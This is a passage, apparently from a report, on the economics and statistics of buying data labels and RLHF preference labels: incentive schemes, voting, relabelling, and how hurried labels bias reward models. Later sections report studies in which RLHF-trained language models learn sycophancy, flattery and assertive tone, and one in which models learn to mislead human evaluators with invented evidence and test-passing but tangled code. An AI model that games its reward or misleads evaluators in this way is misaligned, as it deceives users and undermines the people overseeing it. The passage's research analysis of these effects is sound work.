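Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that if annotators can all use an easy shortcut, such as judging an essay by its length or formatting, no payment rule based only on their reports, without advance knowledge of how judgements are distributed, can guarantee that they earn the most by judging carefully and reporting honestly. Such a rule cannot distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length. Gao and colleagues add that participants told the truth in some earlier experiments with peer prediction, but in another they colluded on uninformative answers.

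*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) notes that Gao and colleagues' analysis assumes everyone reads the low-effort cue identically, but still considers the criticism potentially very strong because such cues are common. The assumption is close to true for length. The paper also describes a fix by Kong and Schoenebeck, which pays annotators who make more effort for correctly predicting the low-effort answers of those who make less. This requires careful annotators to see whatever hurried ones see, which is reasonable here because anyone who has read both replies knows which is longer.

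*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies annotators who see quality on a continuous scale but have to answer yes or no. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the buyer can't choose the cutoff between the two answers. In the paper's main example, people who grade one another's assignments would mark half of them unsatisfactory. A buyer couldn't use the rule to get annotators to flag only the worst 5% of replies. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) warns that paying for effort may disadvantage people who have little time or don't know the task well.

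### Checking against a trusted label

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler method. A trusted evaluator judges some of the items, and the buyer pays annotators for matching those judgements and a fixed amount for everything else. An annotator's pay doesn't depend on what her colleagues do, so she has no reason to join them in a shortcut. Gao and colleagues used a system like this for peer grading in a large class over three years and report that it worked well.

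Gao and colleagues prove that combining trusted checks with peer prediction requires more checks than using trusted checks alone, even though the combination uses more information. Their proof covers all the suitable peer-prediction rules they know of. In the example, a careful reader earns 25 cents more on average than someone who chooses by length when a pair is checked, but about 25 cents less under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. If the buyer combined the two, it would have to check more than half of the pairs before the group earned more by reading carefully, even if reading took no effort. With fixed pay for unchecked pairs, every check adds to the incentive to read carefully.

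Trusted checks alone can be expensive. Dasgupta and Ghosh call random checking "very wasteful of effort" at the scale it would require. Suppose careful reading takes three extra minutes, worth $1.50 at $30 an hour, and the buyer checks one pair in ten. On a piece rate, the annotator would have to earn $60 for a match on a checked pair to make careful reading worthwhile. On an hourly wage with no tight target time, the vendor already pays for those three minutes, so a much smaller reward might be enough.

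## Many quick labels or fewer careful ones

Bonuses, gold questions and trusted checks cost money that a buyer could spend on more labels. A buyer with a fixed budget can label more items, collect several labels per item, or pay for more time on each label.

For example, an annotator might label 80% of comments correctly when spending 60 seconds on each, and 92% when spending 120 seconds. At $20 an hour, a buyer with $2,000 could pay for 100 hours of this work. The comments themselves would be free and unlimited in supply.

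| Labels for each comment | Seconds per comment | Comments | Accuracy | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quick | 60 | 6,000 | 80% | 1,200 |
| One careful | 120 | 3,000 | 92% | 240 |
| Three quick, majority vote | 180 | 2,000 | 89.6% | 208 |
| Five quick, majority vote | 300 | 1,200 | 94.2% | 70 |
| Three careful, majority vote | 360 | 1,000 | 98.2% | 18 |

The accuracy of a vote comes from a formula in *Get Another Label?* by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008). If 2*N* + 1 annotators are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

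$$q = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \binom{2N+1}{i}\, p^{\,2N+1-i}(1-p)^i$$

For three quick labels, this is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%.

One careful label is more accurate than a vote of three quick ones and takes a minute less. The buyer can reduce the time voting takes by asking for a third label only when the first two differ, which happens on 32% of comments. That cuts the average to 139 seconds per comment without changing the accuracy, but it is still slower than one careful label.

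One practical advantage of redundancy is that buyers can check they received what they ordered by counting the labels, whereas a buyer that orders careful labels may receive quick ones. However, redundancy reduces the number of items a given budget can cover. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowdworkers labelled each example for a total of 41p, including platform fees. The same money would have bought single labels for about three times as many examples.

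### When more votes don't help

The formula assumes that annotators make mistakes independently of one another. But some comments are harder than others. Suppose a quarter of all comments contain slang that most people misread. If annotators get 35% of those right and 95% of the rest, a single annotator is still right 80% of the time.

| Labels per comment | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if most people misread the slang |
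|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.8% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 78.7% |

After three labels per item, extra votes make the dataset less accurate, because the common misreading becomes more likely to get a majority. With enough votes, accuracy would fall to 75%.

An audit can reveal this problem cheaply. When the auditor finds a wrong label, the buyer can ask another annotator to label the same comment without seeing the first answer. The new label will be wrong 20% of the time if errors are independent, but 54% of the time in the slang example.

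Preference labels probably resemble the slang example more than the one with independent errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. *CleanRM* (2026) likewise criticises methods that assume the same error rate for every pair of replies.

### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote gives all annotators equal weight, even when one is much better than the others. Sheng and colleagues consider three annotators whose accuracies are evenly spaced. If the middle annotator is right 80% of the time, the vote is more accurate than the best annotator only if the best annotator is right less than about 90% of the time.

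In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating annotators' error rates from their labels alone, without any known answers. It works as follows:

1. Guess the answer to each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses to estimate how often they give each label for each answer.
3. Use these error rates to calculate the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to reliable annotators.
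4. Estimate the error rates again from these probabilities, and repeat until the results stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara label 100 comments as safe or unsafe, with both answers equally common. Ana is right 95% of the time and the other two 70%, but the buyer doesn't know this. All three agree on 47 comments, Ana is outvoted on 11, and Ben and Cara are outvoted on 21 each. These are the average counts their accuracies would produce.

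To keep the arithmetic short, give each annotator a single accuracy instead of a separate error rate for each answer. Ana agrees with the majority on 89 comments, and Ben and Cara on 79 each. The odds that Ana is right when the others outvote her are therefore

$$\frac{0.89}{0.11} \times \left(\frac{0.21}{0.79}\right)^2 \approx 0.57$$

This is a 36% chance, so the majority is still the better guess, but the method no longer treats those 11 comments as certain mistakes by Ana. It counts them partly against Ben and Cara, which lowers their estimated accuracy and gives Ana more weight in the next round.

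| Round | Ana's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Cara's | Chance that Ana is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 6 | 90% | 72% | 56% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

The final labels are 95% accurate, compared with 88.9% for the majority vote.

Now suppose the three compare chatbot replies, and Ben and Cara always choose the longer one without reading either. The longer reply is better in 60% of the pairs. Ben and Cara outvote Ana whenever she disagrees, so the first guess gives them perfect records. Ana, who is still right 95% of the time, agrees with them on only 59% of pairs. Further rounds change nothing, because Ben and Cara's perfect records keep their choices as the labels. The final labels are 60% accurate, and a vendor that removed the annotator with the lowest score would dismiss Ana.

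If the estimates of annotators' error rates are roughly right, a buyer can use them to collect fewer labels as well as to combine labels. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes simulations in which the buyer stops collecting labels for an item once confident enough of the answer. Weighting the annotators by accuracy let the same budget cover roughly 23% to 50% more items, depending on the setting.

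The buyer can also train on every label, including conflicting ones, instead of taking a vote. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) finds that a model learns faster this way if it can accurately represent how annotators choose labels. If it can't, combining the labels first is slower but safer.

### Another label or another item?

Sheng and colleagues tested when relabelling is worthwhile by randomly corrupting the labels in 12 datasets and training decision trees on them. On a dataset of mushrooms, adding new examples worked better than relabelling the old ones when they started with 50 examples and labels were 80% accurate. Relabelling worked better when they started with 100 examples and labels were only 60% accurate. With that many examples, adding more could improve the tree less, and the labels were poor enough that correcting them could improve it a great deal.

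Relabelling is also worthwhile when items are expensive. When labels were 60% accurate and an item cost three times as much as a label, five labels per item beat one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

Choosing which items to relabel helped further. Average accuracy was 73.7% when every item got extra labels in turn, and 79.5% when the extra labels went to items that were uncertain according to both their existing labels and a set of trained models. Choosing the items with the most evenly split labels worked badly in the long run, because it put most of the labels on a few items and never returned to those where everyone had agreed on the wrong answer. If labelers are 60% accurate, three matching labels are wrong 23% of the time.

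Annotators who are right only 60% of the time are barely better than a coin toss. The simulated errors were also independent, whereas Sheng and colleagues expected real annotators to make correlated errors, which would make relabelling less useful. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) also used artificial errors, with images of handwritten digits. They too found that relabelling becomes more important as the error rate rises.

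In experiments with real annotators' labels, labelling new items has worked better than relabelling old ones. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) set a budget of 12,000 labels for each of four language tasks, including recognising offensive statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Labelling 12,000 examples once each gave better results than labelling 4,000 three times each, on every task and with all three models they tried. The table shows average accuracy across the models on two of the tasks.

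| How the labels were used | Offensive statements | Whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 examples, one label each | 81.5% | 58.7% |
| 4,000 examples, three labels each | 80.4% | 56.9% |
| 10,000 examples, with 1,000 suspicious ones relabelled | 81.6% | 59.1% |
| 12,000 examples with the best available labels (over budget) | 82.0% | 59.6% |

Chen and colleagues recommend the targeted relabelling in the third row. They trained a model on 10,000 single labels, picked the 1,000 examples it fitted worst, and bought two more labels for each. The gain over single labels was small, but even the best available labels would have added less than a point, because the original ones were already good enough for these models to learn from.

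The best choice also depends on the size of the budget. Mallen and Belrose's *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at a notional $1 each with less accurate ones at 10 cents. They trained a language model on the cheap labels first and then on the good ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget.

| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
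|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Small budgets favoured cheap labels here. With $65, the buyer can't afford enough good labels to teach the model the task. Beyond a certain number, more cheap labels add little, and good ones become the better purchase. Larger models reached that point with fewer labels, apparently because they already had most of the ability the task required. The cheap labels came from a small language model rather than hurried people, so the prices at which good labels become the better purchase won't apply directly to human annotation.

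### One label per item in a test set

Test sets have different requirements from training data, because the buyer often only wants to know which of two models is better. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, for yes-or-no labels and a large enough budget, the best way to find out is to label as many items as possible, once each.

They score each item +1 if only the better model matches the label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 otherwise. If labels have accuracy *q* and the better model's true accuracy is higher by *ε*, the average score is

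$$(2q - 1)\,\varepsilon$$

Replacing one quick label with a vote of three raises 2*q* − 1 from 0.6 to 0.792, which makes the average score 1.32 times as large. But the buyer gets only a third as many items, which makes the random variation in that average about √3, or 1.73, times as large. A vote of three can never make the average score more than 1.5 times as large, whatever the annotators' accuracy, so the loss of items always matters more.

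If two models are 80% and 82% accurate and make independent errors, a comparison using the 100-hour budget and one quick label per item identifies the better model about 95% of the time. This falls to 90% with three quick labels per item and 86% with five. One careful label per item also gives about 95%. Careful labels take twice as long, which increases the random variation 1.41 times, but they also widen the expected gap between the models' scores 1.40 times, so the two effects nearly cancel.

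Dorner and Hardt's proof covers only large budgets, but they also checked nearly five billion smaller cases by computer, and one label per item was consistently better. They list several exceptions. One is when a buyer wants to know how accurate a model is, not just which model is better. A model that is 85% accurate would score only 71% against the quick labels. Another is when test items are expensive. In the example, three quick labels per item are better than one once an item costs about 1.7 times as much as a quick label, but one careful label becomes better than either at a much lower item cost.

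The most serious exception is a model that shares the annotators' mistakes. If annotators always prefer the longer reply, a model that does the same scores 100% against their labels, although it is right only 60% of the time. A model that chooses correctly 85% of the time, whether or not the better reply is longer, scores 57%. Labeling more items makes the buyer more confident in the wrong model. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels per item for a small sample, and using the disagreements to improve the instructions and the choice of annotators before ordering single labels for the rest.

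Their result also assumes that the majority's answer is the one the buyer wants. A single label can't show whether people were split 51 to 49 or unanimous. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that collecting more responses per item can be an efficient way to reach statistical significance when the measure accounts for how opinions are spread.

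Even a buyer interested in the range of opinion may do better to spread its labels across more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three datasets of emotions in conversation to predict how a panel of annotators would vote. In one dataset, the first extra vote on an item reduced the prediction error by 0.58 units and the next by only 0.22. When the aim was to predict votes across many items, spreading the budget worked better than concentrating it at all 15 budgets tested.

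### Hurrying annotators on purpose

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) deliberately made annotators work too fast to be accurate. They showed workers a stream of images, each for a tenth of a second, and asked them to press the space bar whenever they saw a dog. The researchers told workers in the instructions that nobody expected them to catch every dog.

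People took 378 milliseconds on average to react, by which time three more images had gone past. The researchers measured this delay on known images and used it to estimate which image each keypress referred to. They also showed the images to each worker in a different random order. If workers were looking for a dog, a late keypress might land on a cat in one worker's stream and a car in another's, but the dog would be near the keypress in both. Combining five workers' keypresses therefore cancelled most of the errors.

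The table compares this method with a vote of three people working at their own pace. It reports precision and recall, as in the planet experiment.

| Task | Seconds per item, own pace | Seconds per item, fast | Precision, own pace / fast | Recall, own pace / fast | Total time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding images | 1.7 | 0.1 | 97% / 97% | 96% / 81% | 10.2 times faster |
| Finding positive tweets | 4.25 | 0.25 | 93% / 94% | 97% / 84% | 10.2 times faster |
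| Finding synonyms | 6.23 | 0.6 | 89% / 88% | 94% / 86% | 6.2 times faster |
| Finding articles on a topic | 14.33 | 2 | 96% / 95% | 94% / 81% | 10.8 times faster |

The fast method missed more items, but a buyer collecting pictures of dogs can make up for that by showing workers more pictures. With ten workers instead of five, recall for images rose to 96%, and the method was still about five times faster.

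Shuffling the images makes timing errors independent, but it doesn't help with images that everyone finds hard. In the image task, 72% of the missed images were unusual examples of their category, so a dog dataset built this way would have too few rare breeds, such as otterhounds. When workers had to react to images without a dog, they found only 31% of them. To reach 90%, the researchers had to slow the stream to half a second per image, which left the method only twice as fast as normal work.

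The experiment is good evidence that a buyer can recover accurate labels from hurried workers if it plans for their errors. Krishna and colleagues chose the speed, measured the errors it caused and told workers that mistakes were acceptable. A vendor that cuts a target time without taking any of these steps gets the errors and has no way to correct them.

### Preference labels

Developers commonly collect one preference label per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) imitates this practice by using only one of the four labels for each pair in the MultiPref dataset. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, was far more careful. Its 29 full-time annotators each compared about 40 sets of three replies a day, which gave them about 12 minutes per set and time to check facts. Two people labelled each prompt independently. *Omni-Reward* (2025) used three annotators per item for its test set and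 discarded 15% of the items because their preferences conflicted. Discarding these items makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it can also remove the close cases on which good models differ.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) supports the case for volume. The researchers used simulated noise to reverse 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels. The models still improved with more comparisons along the same kind of curve, although the researchers expect noisy labels to require more comparisons. However, this was the most favourable kind of noise, because it came from the Bradley-Terry model, which reverses close choices more often than clear ones and adds no bias towards long replies.

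*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides evidence against relying on volume alone. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs from public datasets did not improve on the developers' initial model, while adding checked pairs kept improving it. In a smaller comparison, human checking raised the average score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for checking by language models alone. However, the developers had set aside the pairs with human labels for an earlier stage, so the result for the 12 million pairs is better evidence about cheap machine labels than about hurried annotators.

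A buyer can also combine the two approaches. *CleanRM* proposes training a reward model on many noisy preferences and using a few clean ones to correct for the noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that estimate each annotator's reliability and then choose which pair to label and whom to ask. The choice of pairs can matter as much as the number of labels when the budget is tight. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports better results from selecting informative pairs than from random sampling.

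### When cheap labels are the rational choice

If a developer wants to know which of two spam filters is better and has millions of unlabelled comments, quick labels are a sensible purchase. The developer would learn less from having a comment labelled a second time than from having a new one labelled. Random errors weaken the comparison but don't favour either filter, and nobody will rely on the label of a particular comment. Money spent on making each label more accurate may therefore be wasted.

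This argument needs five conditions:

1. Annotators are right more often than wrong on every kind of item that matters.
2. Their errors don't follow a pattern that a model could learn or already shares.
3. New items are cheap and still add information.
4. The buyer cares about the dataset as a whole, not about individual labels.
5. Quick labels cost the buyer less than careful ones.

The last condition is not met under an ordinary piece rate, which is the same for quick and careful labels. Quick labels cost the buyer less only if the buyer pays by the hour or negotiates a lower rate.

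A buyer that chooses volume also needs to measure how much accuracy it is giving up. For comparing two models, 6,000 quick labels at 80% accuracy are worth about 3,060 careful ones, which is just enough to justify the quicker work. At 75% accuracy, they are worth only about 2,130, which is not enough.

Spam labels can meet all five conditions. Comparisons of legal answers will probably fail the second condition, because hurried annotators may judge the answers by length, and another 50,000 comparisons would contain the same mistake.

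## What hurried labels do to the trained model

An annotator who runs out of time to compare two replies can guess, or can pick the one that looks better at a glance. Guessing causes random errors, which favour each reply equally often regardless of content and make it harder for a model to learn what people prefer. Picking by appearance causes systematic errors, which repeatedly favour the same feature, such as length or a confident tone, so the model learns to prefer that feature instead.

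### Two kinds of error in a reward model

Suppose careful annotators prefer one reply to another 88% of the time, which means a gap of two points in the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators flip a coin on a share *h* of comparisons, and *p* is the share of careful annotators who choose the better reply, the reward model learns from

$$P(\text{better reply chosen}) = (1 - h)\,p + \frac{h}{2}$$

When *h* is 40%, the 88% falls to 73% and the gap between the two replies' scores narrows to about one point. The better reply still scores higher, and would unless every label were a guess.

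If the hurried annotators choose the longer reply instead, the effect depends on which reply is longer. The table shows the gap that a reward model would learn if it fitted each pair exactly.

| Replies | All labels careful | 40% coin flips | 40% choose the longer reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reply is longer | 2.00 | 0.99 | 2.56 |
| Better reply is shorter | 2.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Equally good, one longer | 0 | 0 | 0.85 for the longer |

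Once hurried annotators make more than 43% of the choices, the longer reply scores higher even though it is worse. If only 60% of careful people prefer the shorter reply, that threshold falls to 17%.

Collecting more labels helps when hurried annotators choose at random, because with enough data the developer can measure even a small gap accurately. It doesn't help when they choose by length. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this point about annotators under psychological strain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If strain affects a share *f* of the labels and shifts those choices by *δ*, the average shifts by *fδ*, however many labels the developer buys. The paper offers a hypothesis and no data on annotators, but the same algebra applies to deadlines.

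Training the chatbot then magnifies whatever the reward model has learned. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. If *λ* is the strength of that penalty, an advantage of *Δr* in the reward multiplies the odds of a reply by

$$e^{\Delta r / \lambda}$$

If the chatbot originally wrote equally good long and short replies equally often, the 0.85-point advantage raises the share of long ones to 84% with *λ* at 0.5. Halving the penalty would almost exactly make up for the random guesses in the table, because it doubles the effect of a gap that the guesses had halved. But it would also raise the share of long replies to 97%. A developer who responds to weak results by lowering the penalty therefore offsets the guessing but strengthens the bias toward long replies.

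Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested whether public reward models give higher scores to sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

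The experiment is good evidence that optimising a model against a biased reward passes the bias on to the model, but it can't show how much of the bias came from haste. An annotator who shares the user's mistake and doesn't look it up will prefer the reply that agrees with the user, but a careful annotator who values tact might prefer it too.

### How much random error a model can absorb

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much simulated labelling errors harm a model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying to users in a dialogue. They labelled pairs of outputs with a large reward model, treated its labels as correct, and then made between 5% and 50% of them wrong. They trained a small language model on each set of labels and used the same reward model to judge how often its outputs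 beat those of the same model before this training.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of error lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, and did harm only at 50%, when the labels contained no information.

The paper's 30-point loss applies only close to the point where labels become useless. A guess is right half the time, so annotators who were otherwise perfect would have to guess on 80% of comparisons to get 40% of them wrong. Real annotators would need fewer guesses because they already make errors. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are wrong. A group that starts at 30% would reach 40% by guessing on half of the comparisons.

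*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports that an automatic check flagged 39% of the 321,600 human-labelled pairs in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, as possibly wrong. The check can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual but honest preference, so estimates like this probably count some differences of taste as errors.

Newer work confirms that moderate random error does limited harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 80.4% on a standard test when a quarter of its training labels were arbitrary, close to its score with the original labels. It scored 75.7% when half were arbitrary and 53.2%, barely above chance, when all were. When half the labels are arbitrary, about a quarter are wrong, so the modest loss fits the earlier experiment. Models also kept improving with more data in the scaling study that reversed a third of its labels.

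Gao and colleagues also conclude that the error rate matters more than the type of error, but they tested only three types: flipping labels at random, flipping close calls more often, and adding random mistakes to the scores behind the labels. None of these favoured long or confident replies. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* describes simulated control tasks in which errors were linked to features of the behaviour being compared. In some settings, these errors significantly harmed a leading method designed to withstand noise. Controlling a simulated robot is very different from writing replies, but the result is a reason not to apply the reassuring figures to annotators who all take the same shortcut.

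### Confident mistakes

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides errors. They told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowd workers who hadn't seen those instructions to mark factual errors in the replies. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves for comparison.

The crowd workers found too few factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive replies. They thought cautious replies contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer, apparently because cautious replies were shorter and made fewer claims. A separate group rated overall quality, and its ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Factual errors lowered these ratings much less than a refusal to answer did.

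Simple carelessness doesn't explain these results. In a related experiment in the paper, the researchers slipped in replies to the wrong question, and annotators rated them lower than the genuine reply more than 97% of the time. A vendor that used mismatches this obvious as gold questions would have approved nearly all of these annotators. Hosking and colleagues didn't vary the time allowed, so their results don't show how much haste adds to the bias. It probably adds some, because annotators notice tone immediately but need time to check a fact.

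They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than another company's model when people rated the two equally good. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness more than quality. It is only preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

A slight bias in the labels can become a stronger one in the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of replies from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one reply in a pair contained jargon, it was the preferred reply 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote replies to add jargon, padding, lists, flattery or vague claims, changing as little else as possible. These features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average)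 but positively with the reward model's (0.36). On jargon and vagueness, reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of human judges more than half the time. The study doesn't prove that the training labels caused the models' preferences.

### Training a model to convince the evaluator

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects people's ability to judge a model's output. The model answered questions about a long passage in one task and wrote programs in the other. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and earned more if they judged correctly.

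The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, with a reward model based on human judgements of similar answers and with one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs, so they imitated how people test them. People in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the programming model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests.

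| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the models' output more often after training, although its correctness barely changed. They put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. Rewarding true correctness instead improved the model's answers, and its mistakes misled people far less often.

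The time limits in this study applied to the people who judged the finished models, not to those whose labels trained them, and the study never compared a model trained on hurried labels with one trained on careful labels. The task-specific judgements came from people working without a time limit, the Arena voters were not a vendor's annotators, and nobody labelled the programs used in training.

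Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs may also explain much of the experiment's result. The reward models for the question task never received the passage, and the model in training received only its opening, which was too little to answer nearly nine questions in ten. When they gave both the whole passage and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose above 70% and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness. When they cut the passages again, the newer model learned little, but it still didn't gain reward at the expense of correctness. They reran only the version with Arena votes and did not repeat the tests on people.

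The original researchers reply that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check a long text. This is a fair but extreme imitation of an annotator who doesn't read the source. The experiment is therefore some evidence of what can happen when a reward can't depend on the facts, but weak evidence about normal training, where at least some annotators check the facts.

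### Can developers clean the data afterwards?

Developers have many ways to reduce the effect of bad labels. Gao and colleagues got better results by discarding pairs where the preference was uncertain, even when this removed more than half the data. Discarding them helped with two of their three types of error but not with completely random label flips, which were as common among the clear pairs as among the uncertain ones. They also measured certainty using the reward model that defined the right answers, and no buyer has access to such a model.

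Work on cleaning has grown since then. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares 13 cleaning methods and notes that nobody had tested them systematically before. *RE-PO* (2026) is a method for training on data with some unreliable labels, including those from annotators who made little effort. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2026) gives mathematical guarantees for training on mislabelled and uncertain preferences.

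These methods weaken the case for paying to prevent random errors. They are less convincing as a remedy for shortcuts that most annotators take, because a method that flags labels that differ from the rest will miss these. Even *CleanRM* relies on a few clean labels, so somebody still has to pay for careful work.

Developers can also target a bias they already know about. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the padded or flattering reply was marked as worse. This reduced how often the reward model disagreed with human judges from 39.4% to 32.5%, a useful gain, though most of the disagreement remained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes excessive length and formatting as easier to detect and correct than sycophancy, which buyers may not think to mention in their instructions.

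### Human labels are only part of the training data

Developers now use AI judges for many comparisons and automatic checks for much of mathematics and programming. The result of a unit test, for example, doesn't depend on how confident a program looks. Hurried preference labels matter much less where such checks cover what the buyer wants.

AI judges are a less complete solution. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI-generated preferences had error rates of 15% to 41%, which overlap with the rates for people. In experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges preferred the more flattering reply about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Those judges were older models such as GPT-4o. Newer ones may do better, but a buyer would need careful human labels to find out.

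### Tracing a fault to a batch

Outsiders can't identify the effect of a particular vendor's working conditions on a chatbot. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that public preference datasets usually omit workload, breaks and time on task, and sometimes even which annotator produced which label. The vendor and the buyer may have these records, and could check whether annotators' choices changed on the day the target time was shortened, while the prompts and instructions stayed the same. Until someone publishes such a comparison, any claim about whether a vendor's deadlines harmed a chatbot is a guess.

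Even the buyer may be unable to trace a fault in the chatbot to the labels that caused it. The buyer combines labels from many annotators to train a reward model, uses that model alongside other data to train the chatbot, and tests the result on dozens of measures. *How Humans Help LLMs* calls the chatbot's performance an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for one annotator's effort. The buyer's staff may also miss persuasive mistakes when they test the chatbot.

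Retraining without a suspect batch can help, but only if the other batches are better. Suppose a buyer trains a reward model on ten equal batches, and in one of them annotators decide 40% of comparisons by length, choosing the longer reply. The model then scores a longer reply 0.08 points above an equally good shorter one, and removing the bad batch eliminates the advantage. If annotators do the same in all ten batches, the advantage is 0.85 points and stays there whichever batch the buyer removes, so retraining does not reveal the problem.

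*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee et al., 2025) presents a way to trace a reward model's faults to individual labels. An influence function estimates how the model's performance on a chosen test set would change if one training label counted for slightly more or less. The researchers reversed 6.6% of the labels in a set of 15,000 training pairs to favour longer replies, and used a test set of 2,629 pairs in which the better reply was concise. Their method was better at finding the reversed labels than GPT-4o or several standard outlier detection methods. When they applied it to the original labels, human judges considered 47 of 100 flagged labels wrong.

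A buyer could sort the flagged labels by vendor to see whether one vendor supplied more than its share of them. But the buyer must first suspect a specific bias and build a test set for it, and about half the flagged labels may be fine. The method also traces faults in the reward model used to train the chatbot, rather than in the chatbot itself.

The difficulty of tracing a chatbot's quality to its labels reduces the buyer's incentive to pay for careful work, even though the buyer suffers if the chatbot is bad. Giving annotators twelve minutes instead of six for each of 50,000 comparisons adds $150,000 in wages at $30 an hour. The manager who approves the order sees that cost immediately. Any benefit appears months later, in a chatbot that has also changed in other ways, so the manager can't show that the extra time produced it. If the buyer has ten vendors and pays only one for careful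 work, the benefit is even smaller.

The vendor also has less incentive to work carefully when faults are hard to trace. In the earlier example, cutting corners stopped being profitable once it raised the chance of losing a buyer with five more orders by about six percentage points. If the buyer can trace only one fault in fifty to its source, such faults raise that chance by at most two points, so cutting corners is still profitable.

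A buyer can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the effect of time before placing a large order. It could have two comparable groups of annotators label the same 5,000 pairs, one with six minutes per pair and the other with twelve, and train a reward model on each set of labels. It could then test both models on pairs where the shorter or less confident reply is known to be right, to see whether the extra time changed what the models learned. Wages would come to $45,000, less than a third of the cost of doubling the time on the full order.

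## Annotators who use AI to do the work

An annotator can work faster by pasting the task into a chatbot and submitting the result. Suppose a vendor pays $20 for each written answer to a question like the tenant's. An annotator who takes 40 minutes to research and write an answer earns $30 an hour. If she spends five minutes copying and tidying a chatbot's answer instead, she earns $240 an hour.

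An answer that an annotator writes in a hurry often looks rushed. But a chatbot's answer is fluent and well organised even if it gets a fact wrong, such as the deadline for returning a deposit, so a reviewer with three minutes to check it will probably approve it.

Hourly pay reduces the temptation to use AI but doesn't remove it, because an annotator who finishes early can still bill for the full 40 minutes. Tight target times add pressure. The retail expert at Mercor began using chatbots after her target fell to three and a half hours.

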